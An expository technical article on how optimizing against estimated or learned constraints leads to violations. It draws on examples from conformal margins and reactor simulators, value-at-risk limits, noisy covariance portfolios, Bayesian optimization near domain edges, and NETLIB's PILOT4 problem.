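Both patterns occur in linear planning problems. If a factory has unbiased estimates of several capacities that every plan must respect, the low estimates tend to be the ones that bind, and on average the best plan looks no better than the true optimum. Errors in the estimated amount of a resource that each product uses act more like parallel routes, because the optimizer can choose which estimates to rely on and tends to choose those with lenient errors. Suppose three products earn the same per tonne and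 really need the same amount of fuel, and fuel is the only limit. The optimal plan makes only the product with the lowest estimated fuel use. If the errors are independent and symmetric, there is an 87.5% chance that this plan needs more fuel than the factory has.

The example of the bridges in a row may explain why noise made an optimizer too cautious in an experiment in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026). The optimizer planned a path around a forbidden disk to a goal, inside a square workspace. When the researchers added random noise to the exact distances from these limits, the planner stopped short of the goal, as if unsafe regions blocked its way. A path has to pass a check at every step, so a single false alarm can rule it out. The constraint violations came from an error in the speed that the planner assumed. With exact distances but an 80% error in that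 speed, it chose paths that looked safe, but the actual motion clipped the disk and sometimes left the workspace.

### What a test on random points can guarantee

Engineers often test a constraint model on random points and set a margin from the errors they find. In *split conformal prediction*, a popular method, they evaluate the true constraint at a sample of points not used to fit the model, then set the margin just large enough for about 90% of the errors. (With 99 points, the margin is the 90th smallest error.) A margin *covers* a point if the model's error there is no larger than the margin. The method guarantees at least a 90% chance of covering a new point from the same source, averaged over samples, however bad the model is.

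The *selected risk* is the probability that the solution an optimizer returns breaks the true constraint. Thind and colleagues prove that the guarantee for random points puts no bound on it. In their example, a solution is a point (u, v) in a square, with both coordinates between 0 and 1:

true constraint: h = u + v − 1 ≤ 0
constraint model: ĥ = v − 1 ≤ 0

The model ignores u, so its error h − ĥ is u. Over the whole square, the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so with a large sample the 90% margin is about 0.9. With this margin added, the model accepts every point with v ≤ 0.1.

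The optimizer minimizes βu − v, where β varies from task to task. Raising v always lowers the objective, so the solution always has v = 0.1. If β is positive, the best u is 0, so h = −0.9 and the solution is safe. If β is negative, the best u is 1, so h = 0.1 and the solution breaks the true constraint. The selected risk is therefore the share of tasks with a negative β, which can range from 0% to 100% even though the margin still covers 90% of random points.

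Raising the coverage to 99% moves the margin to about 0.99, but the solution at u = 1 still breaks the constraint, by only 0.01. That would be an improvement for an engineer who can tolerate small violations, but a violation of any size counts under the theorem.

The model in this example is never too strict, but Thind and colleagues get the same result with the least-squares fit v − ½, whose errors average zero. The example does need an objective that depends on u, the variable the model ignores. The theorem also allows a selected risk of zero, so it doesn't show that optimizers generally end up at points where the model is too lenient, only that coverage of random points can't rule this out.

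*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* had offered a guarantee for the solution the optimizer returns. According to Thind and colleagues, the proof assumes that, among points with the same true feasibility, whether the margin covers the model's error at a point is independent of whether the optimization problem accepts that point. This is hard to believe for points that violate the true constraint, because the model can accept such a point with the margin added only if its error there is larger than the margin.

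The standard remedy for test points that come from the wrong population is to reweight them. If the optimizer visits a region three times as often as random sampling does, each test point in that region counts three times. Fannjiang and colleagues (2022) used this idea in biomolecule design, where a model's predictions also determine which candidates researchers examine next.

Thind and colleagues prove that reweighting doesn't work for solutions on the modelled limit. The limit is usually a thin surface in the space of solutions, like a line across a square, so a random point has zero probability of landing exactly on it. The proof also covers models with flat regions, where a limit could be thick enough for random points to hit. Limits for different margins don't overlap, so at most countably many margins can have a limit with positive probability. The margin is itself one of the measured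 errors, and if these have a continuous distribution, the margin has zero probability of equalling any of those values.

But the optimizer lands on this surface whenever the learned constraint is active, as it was for most solutions in two of the simulations. No finite weight can make a zero probability positive. However, the theorem doesn't determine how large the errors on the surface are. If the error varies smoothly, random points very close to the limit should have nearly the same errors as points on it, and engineers could use those random points to set the margin.

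### A reactor, a chemical plant and a water network

Thind and colleagues ran their experiments on three simulators, which they treated as the true constraints. The optimizer used only a learned model of each constraint. A methane reactor had to produce a minimum flow of benzene, and the optimizer chose its gas flows, temperature and dimensions. A chemical plant had to deliver a minimum flow of product. A water network with 34 pipes, modelled on Hanoi's, had to maintain enough pressure at every junction, and the optimizer chose the pipe diameters.

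In the first experiment, it solved 200 tasks in each of five runs per simulator, with and without a conformal margin. The margin covered between 88.9% and 94.0% of random points, but it hardly changed the share of solutions that broke the true constraint:

| Simulator | No margin | Conformal margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

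In six of the fifteen runs, the solutions with the margin broke the constraint slightly more often than those without it. Two design choices make these numbers hard to generalize. The researchers had fitted the reactor and chemical plant models to be too strict at most points, so the conformal margins were small, even slightly negative in two runs, and could hardly have changed much. They also designed two of the five families of objectives to steer the optimizer toward points where the model was too lenient.

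The second experiment is more informative, because its objectives had random weights and no such steering. It covered the reactor and the chemical plant, and used either a formula or a neural network as the constraint model. The margin was either constant or varied, increasing where a second network predicted larger errors. Thind and colleagues measured how often the margin covered the constraint model's error at random points, returned solutions and control points. The controls were random points that the optimizer hadn't chosen, but whose modelled distance from the limit was in the same range as that of the returned solutions.

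| Simulator, model and margin | Random points | Controls near the limit | Returned solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, formula, constant | 91% | 88–92% | 53–71% |
| Reactor, network, constant | 96–99% | 86–99% | 19–60% |
| Reactor, network, scaled | 96–99% | 79–93% | 17–46% |
| Chemical plant, formula, constant | 90% | 99–100% | 74–78% |

Each range spans five repetitions. In all 30 runs, the margin covered about 90% or more of random points. It covered less than 90% of the returned solutions in 26 runs, and only 17% in the worst run. The haulage firm would need about 17 equally good routes before a 90% margin failed as often as it did in the worst run.

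In almost every run, the margin covered a share of the controls 12 to 70 percentage points higher than its share of the returned solutions. The controls were also near the limit, so being close to it doesn't explain the whole loss. It explains some of the loss for the neural network with the scaled margin, which covered a smaller share of the controls than of random points. At the chemical plant, the margin covered nearly all of the controls, a larger share than of random points. The model was therefore more reliable near the limit there, but the optimizer still found points where it was unreliable.

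The controls were only a loose match, though. In most configurations, their modelled values spanned 5 to 6 units, while h was −4.69 at a comfortably safe point in the reactor. Some controls may therefore have been well inside the limit, while many of the returned solutions were right on it. In three runs the range was so narrow that the researchers found no controls. A solution with room to spare can also satisfy the true constraint even when the error exceeds the margin, so a coverage of 17% doesn't mean that 83% of the solutions were unsafe.

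Thind and colleagues also varied how hard the optimizer pushed toward the constraint limit. They added a penalty for distance from a fixed point at which the true constraint had plenty of room, and raised its weight in steps from 0 to 1,000. As the penalty grew, the margin covered more of the returned solutions, and in 28 of the 30 runs it ended up covering all of them. This fits the idea that the push toward the limit causes the loss of coverage. But a strong enough penalty gathers the solutions around the fixed point whatever the original objective was, so the high coverage at the end partly reflects how easy that point is to cover.

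They also tried a constant margin with a target of covering 99% of the random points. For the reactor formula, this margin covered every returned solution, but the objective was 20% to 26% worse than with the 90% margin. For the neural network, coverage at the returned solutions was still 3 to 23 percentage points below the target, even though the margin covered at least 98.5% of random points.

All of this evidence comes from simulations with a single learned constraint each, and the experiment with controls used only two of the three simulators. The 17% figure is the worst of 30 runs. How much coverage a margin loses depends on the model, the objectives and the solver, and Thind and colleagues warn that their mixtures of objectives may not resemble those in any particular application. They propose calibrating the margin on the solutions the solver returns instead.

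### Risk limits for traders

Banks have a similar problem with limits on *value-at-risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a given small probability over a given period. A portfolio with a one-day 99% value-at-risk of $1 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. If a bank caps a trader's value-at-risk at $1 million, the constraint is

h(x) = true value-at-risk of portfolio x − $1 million ≤ 0

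The bank can only estimate the first term, usually from past prices. The model is too lenient for any portfolio whose risk it underestimates.

These estimates can be far off. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, analysed US stock returns from 1926 to 2014. With 300 days of data, they couldn't distinguish a 99% value-at-risk of $1 million from anything between $650,000 and $1.49 million. Even 20 years of data left a range of $840,000 to $1.2 million. Some bias can arise without any selection. *See the error of your VARs*, an article on Risk.net, explains that a 95% value-at-risk calculated from sample volatility behaves more like a 93% or 94% one, so losses exceed it on six or seven days in a hundred instead of five.

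Choosing the portfolio adds to this bias. *Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking* (Ju and Pearson, 1998) describes two ways this can happen. A trader who understands the errors in the bank's estimates can deliberately pick portfolios that are riskier than the bank thinks. A trader can also produce the same kind of bias without knowing where the errors are, by designing a portfolio with the bank's estimated *covariance matrix*, the table of how much each asset varies and how the assets move together. Ju and Pearson calculated the bias under three assumptions about the trader's motives and behaviour. The estimated value-at-risk was too low on average in all three, and in some circumstances the bias was very large.

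The two cases call for different defences. If the bank checks each portfolio against a second, unbiased estimate from independent data, the innocent trader's selection no longer distorts the result, but the deliberate trader can learn how the second estimate works and go on exploiting the system.

Deliberate gaming doesn't require an estimation error. *The danger of ignoring trader behaviour in risk management*, also on Risk.net, reports research by John Armstrong and Damiano Brigo on rogue traders, who can take more risk of extreme losses without breaching a value-at-risk limit. Suppose a trade earns $10,000 on 995 days out of a thousand and loses $10 million on the other five. It loses money on only 0.5% of days, so its 99% value-at-risk shows no loss, even if the bank knows the odds exactly. The trade loses the bank about $40,000 a day on average, but about 29% of years (with 250 trading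 days each) would pass without a loss, and in those years the trader could collect a bonus. Danielsson and Zhou likewise conclude that a firm can easily underreport its risk while following the letter of the rules. Better data wouldn't remove these weaknesses in the measure itself.

Innocent selection is harder to spot. MacRae and Watkins argue in *A Disaster Waiting to Happen* that nearly every real portfolio has undergone some, because even a manager who only wants to "look sensible" tends to avoid assets that were volatile in the past. The selection is stronger on a trading floor, where traders and their bonuses together act as an unintended optimizer. Traders look for positions with a high expected return and a low estimated value-at-risk, since these use up little of their limit. If the bank's model underestimates the risk of a position, many traders may buy it independently, leaving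 the bank with the same hidden risk in many separate accounts.

### The portfolio that looks safest

MacRae and Watkins examined the extreme case, in which a computer picks the portfolio with the lowest estimated risk. They used five years of monthly returns on 50 currencies, measured in dollars. Positions could be negative, meaning bets against a currency, and their squares had to add up to 1 so that the computer couldn't reduce risk just by holding less. The winning portfolio bet heavily on French francs and Norwegian kroner and against Maltese pounds, with dozens of smaller positions. Its volatility, the standard deviation of its returns, was 0.26% over the period used to choose it and 7.43% afterwards, nearly 29 times as high.

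The 0.26% was possible because the computer had almost as many positions to adjust as months to fit. A portfolio's return in any month is a weighted sum of the 50 currency returns, and 50 weights are enough to make that sum exactly zero in any 49 months. Over 60 months the computer couldn't make every monthly return zero, but it came close by choosing weights that made chance currency movements in those five years cancel out.

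Going by the estimate, a trader with a volatility limit of 1% could have held almost four times this portfolio, and the actual volatility would have been about 29%. The volatility of the portfolio with the highest estimated risk barely changed, from 51% over the original period to 52% afterwards. MacRae and Watkins compare selection to a golf tournament, where the winner among many equal players must have been lucky but a lone professional among amateurs can win without luck. Similarly, a portfolio whose true risk is far higher than any other's can rank as the riskiest without any help from estimation error.

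Mathematicians have worked out how much of the gap comes from noise. Bouchaud and Potters (2009), in *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory*, review the case of N assets, each with T independent observations. If someone chose the portfolio without looking at the data, the data give an unbiased estimate of its variance. If an optimizer used the data to minimize risk for a required expected return, then for large portfolios

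estimated risk = lowest possible true risk × √(1 − N/T) = actual risk × (1 − N/T)

The chosen portfolio's estimated risk is lower than the risk of the best possible portfolio, and its actual risk is higher by the same factor. With 500 stocks and 2,500 days of data, the actual risk is 25% higher than the estimate. As the number of stocks N approaches the number of days T, the estimated risk falls to zero.

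Comparisons with real data come out above these predictions. In *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II*, Pafka and Kondor discuss an example with 406 assets. Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, built minimum-risk portfolios of 49 US industries, renewing them every 21 trading days, and tested them on data from the 1990s to 2026. The last two columns show actual volatility divided by estimated volatility:

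| Portfolios | Assets | Observations | Expected from noise | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pafka and Kondor | 406 | 654 | 2.6 | about 3 |
| Rice, long window | 49 | 500 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Rice, short window | 49 | 60 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| MacRae and Watkins | 50 | 60 | about 11 | 29 |

The expected figure for the currencies uses a different formula, 1/(1 − √(N/T)), because MacRae and Watkins fixed the sum of squares instead of requiring a return. It assumes equally volatile and uncorrelated assets, so it is only a rough guide. In the other three rows, noise accounts for most of the gap. Rice attributes the rest to markets that change over time and to extreme returns, which the theory leaves out. The remainder is much larger for the currencies, and MacRae and Watkins mention that exchange-rate regimes sometimes shift dramatically. The factor of 29 therefore reflects both selection and changes in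 the currencies, and one portfolio isn't enough to separate the two effects.

Optimizing on so little data can be worse than not optimizing at all. With the 60-day window, Rice's minimum-risk portfolios had an actual volatility of 23.5%, while splitting the money equally among the 49 industries gave 17.9%.

MacRae and Watkins suggest a simple correction, in which the bank looks for combinations of assets with implausibly low estimated volatility and uses outside knowledge to raise each estimate to a plausible minimum. For the currencies, they reasoned that there were about four independent trading blocs, each with a volatility of around 10%, so even a well-spread portfolio should have a volatility of about 10%/√4 = 5%. With this floor, the actual volatility of the safest-looking portfolio would have been only about 1.5 times its estimate. With a floor of 2%, it would have been nearly four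 times the estimate. If the floor is too high, the bank will overestimate the risk of portfolios that really are well hedged and hold less of them than it safely could.

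## Why models are often less accurate near the limits

In the haulage example, the engineer's estimates were equally accurate for every bridge, yet the firm still tended to pick a bridge whose limit the engineer had overestimated. But a constraint model can also have larger errors near a limit than elsewhere, even before anyone optimizes with it. The usual reason, which Maragno and colleagues warned about, is that models lose accuracy away from their data. The loss depends on how far the limit is from the data and on whether the model has the right form.

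### How error grows with distance

Suppose the furnace at the two-product plant must stay below a certain temperature, and the owner wants to predict the temperature from the daily load. The owner fits a straight line to 25 days of records. The loads average 2.5 tonnes with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the temperature on a given day differs from the average for that load by about 10 degrees.

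If the true relation is a straight line, the variance of the fitted line at distance d from the average load is

(σ²/n)(1 + d²/s²)

where σ² is the variance of the daily noise, n is the number of records, and s² is the mean squared distance of the loads from their average. The first term is the variance of the line's height at the average load. The second comes from its slope, which has variance σ²/(ns²). An error in the slope shifts the line by d times that error at distance d, so the slope's variance counts d² times. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up.

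At the average load, the line has a standard error of 2 degrees (10/√25). The limit of 4 tonnes is three standard deviations from the average, so the variance there is ten times as large and the standard error is 6.3 degrees. If each extra tonne heats the furnace by 40 degrees, a 6.3-degree error is equivalent to misplacing the limit by about 0.16 tonnes.

More records at the same loads would shrink the variance everywhere, but it would still be ten times as large at the limit as at the centre. Varying the load more would reduce the variance at the limit in particular. If the loads had a standard deviation of 1 tonne, the limit would be 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, and the variance there would be 3.25 times that at the centre. To get the same variance at the limit with the original loads, the owner would need about three times as many records.

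These errors are as likely to make the modelled limit too strict as too lenient. Their larger variance therefore makes overheating typically worse when it happens, but no more likely for a single plan on that limit.

### When the straight line is wrong

The formula covers only the noise in the records and leaves out any error in the shape of the model. Suppose the true temperature is a straight line plus 4d² degrees, because heat builds up faster at high loads. If the recorded loads are symmetric around their average, the fitted line has the right slope at the centre, and its height includes the average of the extra term over the data, 4s² = 1 degree. The true temperature minus the fitted line is then, on average,

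4(d² − s²)

The line is 1 degree too high at the average load, which is harmless, but 8 degrees too low at 4 tonnes, which makes the model too lenient. With 2,500 records instead of 25, the standard error at the limit would fall to 0.6 degrees, but the line would still be 8 degrees too low. The model would be too strict if the relation curved the other way, and the error could be far larger if the furnace lining began to crack at high loads.

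The owner could fit a quadratic instead, but it would also have to extrapolate. If the loads follow a normal distribution, the quadratic's variance three standard deviations from the mean is about 42 times the straight line's variance at the centre, so with 25 records its standard error there is about 13 degrees. The straight line's typical error at the limit is about 10 degrees, counting both noise and the curvature it leaves out. With 25 records, the straight line therefore predicts the temperature at the limit slightly better, even though the true relationship is curved.

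### Why the records stop short

Operators who think the furnace might fail at 4 tonnes will rarely load it that heavily. If an automatic system shuts the furnace down before it overheats, there will be no records from beyond the limit. Safe days at one load are only weak evidence about heavier loads. A hundred days at 3 tonnes without overheating rule out, with 95% confidence, a daily risk above about 3% at that load, but the owner can't use them to estimate the risk at 4 tonnes without assuming how risk grows with load. If every recorded day was safe, a model that labels all loads safe fits the data perfectly.

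The few records near the limit can also be unrepresentative. Suppose operators exceed 3.5 tonnes only in cold weather, when the furnace loses heat faster. A model that ignores the weather will then underestimate the temperature at high loads in summer.

Power grids are a documented case. Operators need to know whether a combination of generator output, voltages and demand is secure, meaning that it keeps equipment within its limits and the grid settles down after a disturbance. Simulating every combination takes too long, so researchers train models to classify them. Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, explain that grids run in stable conditions most of the time, so historical records contain few critical states, and classifiers trained on these records have gaps in their accuracy. *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven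 Security Assessment of Power Systems* (2018) attributes the missing data to the grid's high reliability. A reliably run grid therefore produces little data about where secure operation ends.

Robotics has the same difficulty. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) notes that examples of unsafe behaviour are hard to collect because a robot usually runs within a safe region. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, try to infer a constraint from expert demonstrations that never violate it. Their method learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves, then generates nearby movements that would have earned a higher reward. It treats these movements as violations, because the expert presumably avoided them to satisfy the constraint.

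In simulations, this method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that also learned from fixed datasets, even though the earlier methods had data from policies that might break the constraint. But the inference depends on the expert having acted nearly optimally, and on a model of the robot's motion trained only on safe behaviour. An optimal expert often works right at the limit, so the training data may include many examples there but none beyond it.

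### Uncertainty at the edge of a domain

Some models estimate how uncertain their predictions are at each point. A popular one is the *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. A *kernel* specifies the covariance of the values at any two points. This covariance usually falls as the distance between the points grows. Given some measurements, the model returns a prediction and a variance for every other point. If the kernel is fixed, the variance depends on where the measurements are but not on the measured values.

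A point at the edge of the domain has neighbours on only one side, so nearby measurements reduce the variance of its value less than they would for an interior point. Suppose a point's value has a correlation of 0.8 with the value at each of two neighbours, one on either side, and the neighbours' values have a correlation of 0.64 with each other. An exact measurement at one neighbour leaves 36% of the original variance, while exact measurements at both leave 22%. The effect is stronger at corners, because the corner of a square has data in only a quarter of the directions around it, and the corner of a cube in only an eighth.

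*Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund, 2026) tested this explanation by changing the kernel so that points near an edge also correlate with the data's mirror images beyond that edge. A rule that always measures the most uncertain point still chose the edge more often than random selection did, but the change reduced the gap by 7% in two dimensions and 28% in six. The correction is partial because the mirror images add no new measurements.

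This argument applies to the edge of the region where measurements can be taken, which may differ from the true limit h(x) = 0. If the true limit runs through the middle of that region, the model can have data on both sides of it.

### Searches that go to the edges first

*Bayesian optimization* uses such a model to search for the best value of a function that is expensive to measure. After each measurement, it updates the model and picks the next point by a score that combines the prediction with the uncertainty. When minimizing, for example, it can choose the point with the lowest value of

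prediction − λ × standard deviation

A larger λ makes the search explore more. The standard deviation is highest at the edges, so the search can take many of its early measurements there.

In *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations* (2017), Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues wrote that nobody had studied this problem systematically. Their correction assumes that the minimum isn't on the edge. When the search proposes a point very close to an edge, the method skips the measurement and instead adds a virtual observation that the function rises toward that edge. On 100 random functions of three variables, this did at least as well as the standard search, but it did slightly worse when the researchers moved the minimum onto the edge.

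Later corrections changed the kernel. *BOCK* (2018) uses cylindrical coordinates, which give the centre of the domain more weight. *Bayesian Optimization over Bounded Domains with the Beta Product Kernel* (2025) uses a kernel that accounts for the domain's edges.

In *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*, Bånkestad and Sjölund (2026) kept the model unchanged and reweighted only the exploration term. In their three-dimensional test, the regions near corners made up 2.5% of the volume but received 60% of the first five measurements under the standard rule, while the interior made up 35% and received 2%. The standard search found the neighbourhood of the best point in only 19% of runs when that point was in the interior, compared with 50% to 69% for the reweighted searches. When the best point was near a corner, the standard search succeeded in 83% of runs and the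 reweighted searches in 17% to 33%. So a correction that helps when tuning a machine-learning program, whose best settings are usually well inside the allowed range, could make results worse in a planning problem whose best solution lies on a limit.

The preference for edges fades as data accumulate. In a two-dimensional test by Bånkestad and colleagues, a search that began with 5 measurements chose its next point near the edge 48% of the time. With 25 measurements, it did so 15% of the time, about as often as random selection. Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, found a similar benefit from more initial data. In a three-dimensional problem where the model had exactly the right kernel, a search that began with one random measurement needed about 94 measurements in total to find the best point, while one that began with 16 needed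 about 76. Because the kernel was right, the wasted measurements can't have been due to a wrong model.

High uncertainty at the edges doesn't draw every search there. In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) studied expected improvement, which scores a new point by how far it might beat the best one so far, on average. They proved that when the measurements are nearly independent, points close to the best one so far score higher than distant points with maximal variance. They attribute visits to the edge to models that assume the function changes very slowly along some variables. Cheon and colleagues nevertheless observed searches that used the same score visiting corners first. The proof assumes that the best measurement so far is better than the model's average, and a search that starts from a single random measurement may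 not meet that condition.

Bayesian optimization measures the uncertain points it visits, so the model improves there. An optimizer that solves a planning problem once, using only the predicted value of the constraint, ignores the uncertainty and may never check the solution. An optimizer that accounts for the uncertainty is more cautious near the edge, where the error bars are wider. Bånkestad and colleagues point out that safe versions of Bayesian optimization, which measure only points they can certify as safe, may have more trouble certifying points near the edge.

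### Many variables

In a cube with many dimensions, nearly all of the volume is close to the surface. The chance that a random point in the unit cube is within t of at least one face is 1 − (1 − 2t)^D, where D is the number of dimensions. With 50 dimensions and t = 0.05, this is 99.5%. A model trained on random points from this cube therefore has nearly all of its training data near the boundary, but it may still be inaccurate there.

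But a point near one face can have typical values in its other 49 coordinates, whereas a point near a corner must be within 0.05 of an end in all 50. A random point has a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of meeting that condition, so a million random points will almost certainly include none near any corner. Even if each of a million data points were near a different corner, only about one in a billion of the cube's 2⁵⁰ corners (about a million billion) would have a point nearby.

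The straight-line formula extends to this case. If the inputs are uncorrelated, each one adds its own d²/s² to the variance. For a large sample of random points in the 50-dimensional cube, each s² is 1/12, which gives:

| Location | Variance relative to the centre |
|---|---|
| Centre of the cube | 1 |
| Centre of a face | 4 |
| Random point, on average | 51 |
| Corner | 151 |

The centre of a face is on the boundary, but the model is much more accurate there than at a typical random point. At a corner, the standard error is only about 1.7 times that of a typical point, but this calculation assumes that the true relation is linear. If it isn't, an accurate fit on random points is weak evidence of accuracy at the corners. If the faces are the only limits, a linear objective has an optimum at a corner, as at the two-product plant.

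The growth in variance also affects searches that use a linear model. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) proved in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that such a search always picks its next point on the boundary if the score it uses to choose points rises with both the prediction and the variance. On two test problems, with 124 and 388 variables, the search picked points almost exactly at the corners. When they mapped the inputs onto a sphere, where every point is equally far from the origin, the linear model matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 variables.

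When a model's measurements are informative only about nearby points, a search can't simply check every corner. *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (2021) says there is "no hope" of evaluating all the faces or vertices before turning to the interior.

### Limits that people test

The furnace owner could avoid most of these problems by measuring at the limit. If the owner runs the furnace at 2.5 tonnes on about half of the 25 days and at 4 tonnes on the other half, the standard error at 4 tonnes drops from 6.3 degrees to 2.8. The 8-degree error from the missing curve also disappears at 4 tonnes, because a line fitted to two loads passes through the average measurement at each. The missing curve now causes the most error between the two loads, where the model's predictions are up to 2.25 degrees too high and therefore too strict.

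Engineers deliberately collect data near the limits when they load test pieces until they break, and researchers do the same in simulators. Giraud and colleagues start from simulated states of a power grid and move step by step toward the security limit, collecting a balanced set of secure and insecure states close to it. A decision tree trained on these states also classified states far from the limit accurately. *Efficient Creation of Datasets for Data-Driven Power System Applications* (2019) describes another method for mapping the limit in detail, for grids with up to 125 control variables.

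Some search methods concentrate their samples near the limit as they run. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Constrained Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization through Optimistic Constraints Estimation*. It keeps measuring points that might still be feasible, even if the model's best estimate is that they are not, so it learns where the limit lies while it optimizes. *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports tests of five algorithms. Two of them placed their first 30 samples mainly on the part of the limit that mattered for the best design. Two others sometimes began on the wrong parts, and in one run, one of them missed a disconnected piece of the limit.

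A model can also happen to be more accurate near a limit without special tests there, as in Thind and colleagues' simulation of a chemical plant. But accuracy usually falls if measurements become scarce before the limit and the model has to extrapolate, especially if nobody has checked the model's form in that range. It doesn't have to fall if people have measured on both sides of the limit, or if well-tested physics gives the right formula. With a limit such as a fixed budget, there may be nothing to estimate.

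Even a well-tested limit may be uncertain in the conditions an optimizer chooses. If the owner's only tests of the furnace at 4 tonnes used 2 tonnes of each product, they would not cover the best plan, which makes 3 tonnes of the first product and 1 of the second. The furnace might run hotter with that mix, even though the total load is the same.

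## How tightly optimized solutions magnify small errors

A constraint model that is accurate to within 0.1% can still be useless at a solution with no slack if the limit applies to a small difference between large quantities. For example, a company that expects revenue of $10 million and costs of $9.99 million has an expected profit of $10,000. If costs turn out 0.1% higher than expected, almost all of that profit is gone, even if nobody selected a favourable estimate or extrapolated beyond the data.

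An optimizer that treats its numbers as exact does nothing to avoid such plans. The solution it finds is called the *nominal solution*. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) studied how well nominal solutions withstand small errors, using 90 linear planning problems from NETLIB. NETLIB is a collection of mostly real-world problems and a standard test for optimization software.

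### Constraint 372

One of these problems, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Its constraint number 372 requires a weighted sum of 28 variables to be at least 23.387405. In the solution found by CPLEX, a commercial solver, 20 of the 28 variables are zero. Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, lists the coefficients and values of the other eight, and multiplying them gives the terms of the sum:

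| Variable | Coefficient | Value in the solution | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₈₈₀ | 1 | 104,958.3 | +104,958.3 |
| x₈₂₇ | −8.598819 | 6,240.5 | −53,660.8 |
| x₈₇₀ | −1.712592 | 14,250.0 | −24,404.4 |
| x₈₇₁ | −0.401597 | 25,910.0 | −10,405.4 |
| x₈₂₈ | −1.88789 | 3,624.6 | −6,842.9 |
| x₈₄₉ | −0.031883 | 174,397.0 | −5,560.3 |
| x₈₂₆ | −15.79081 | 255.6 | −4,036.3 |
| x₈₂₉ | −1.362417 | 18.2 | −24.8 |

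The seven negative terms total about 104,935. Subtracting them from the positive term leaves 23.4, exactly what the constraint requires.

Nemirovski argues that coefficients such as −8.598819 describe technological devices or processes, and that people could hardly know them to more than three or four digits. He treats the coefficient of 1 as exact, because it probably reflects the structure of the problem. If the true values of the other seven coefficients are all 0.1% larger in magnitude, the negative terms grow by about 105 and the sum falls from 23.4 to −81.5, a shortfall of 450% of the right-hand side. An error in the coefficient of x₈₂₇ alone can cause half of this. If its true value is −8.6074 instead of −8.5988, the sum falls by 54, more than twice the right-hand side.

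For any constraint that a solution meets exactly, relative errors of up to ε in the coefficients can cause a violation of up to

ε × (total size of the uncertain terms)

In constraint 372, the uncertain terms total about 4,500 times the right-hand side, so an error of one part in a thousand in the coefficients can cause a violation of 4.5 times the right-hand side. Keeping the violation below 1% requires knowing the coefficients to about two parts in a million. The constraint's multiplier does not reflect this sensitivity, because it measures the value of loosening the limit, not the size of the terms.

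Random errors partly cancel. If the seven errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.1% and 0.1%, the standard deviation of the sum is

(0.001/√3) × √(sum of the squared uncertain terms) ≈ 35

This is still 1.5 times the right-hand side. In Nemirovski's 1,000 random trials, the solution broke the constraint half the time, and the probability of a violation above 150% was 0.18. He gives the average violation as 125%, apparently counting only the trials in which the constraint failed, since the listed terms imply an average of about 63% if the other trials count as zero. *Robust optimization*, a 2002 survey by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, attributes the 450% violation to errors of 0.01%, but this is a misprint, because errors that small can break this constraint by at most 45%.

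### A coin toss, by construction

The solution broke constraint 372 in only half of the trials because the errors were as likely to help as to hurt. In the optimizer's curse, by contrast, the errors on average make the chosen solution look better than it is.

But the trials couldn't have revealed the optimizer's curse, because they produced the "true" coefficients by adding random errors to the nominal ones after the solver had finished. In practice, the true coefficients come first, someone measures them with some error, and the solver chooses a plan using the measurements. The solver would then tend to rely on activities whose measured coefficients were too favourable, just as the factory made the product with the lowest estimated fuel use. As a result, the constraint could fail more than half the time.

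In *Robust Optimization* (2009), Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski can imagine a distribution of the measured data given the true data, but they also doubt that a distribution of the true data given the measured data makes sense in problems like PILOT4, which is one problem with one set of true numbers. They prefer to assume only that the true numbers lie within some range of the measured ones. On that assumption, the 450% violation is a valid worst case, while the 0.18 probability depends on a distribution that nobody has checked.

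The percentages also depend on what the violation is compared with. A shortfall of 105 is 4.5 times the right-hand side but only 0.1% of x₈₈₀. If an operator could raise x₈₈₀ by 0.1% after noticing the shortfall, without breaking another limit, the constraint would hold again. Nemirovski's framework rules out such repairs by assuming that people must fix every decision before they learn the true data and can't tolerate even small violations. Those assumptions are reasonable for the thickness of a beam but less so for a monthly purchase of fuel.

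### The other 89 problems

For the full study, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski treated coefficients in equations as exact, because almost any change to them would break the equation. They also treated coefficients that were fractions with denominators of 100 or less as exact. They then changed the remaining coefficients at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of the constraint's right-hand side, and in 6 of those 13 the violation exceeded 100%.

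The largest violation was 210,000%, in PILOT4. It can't have come from constraint 372, which errors of this size can violate by at most 45%. The uncertain terms in the constraint that was violated must total at least 21 million times its right-hand side.

In the other 77 problems, no violation exceeded 50%, but that is a generous threshold. A plan that overloaded a furnace by 40% would fall below it, so these solutions were not necessarily safe.

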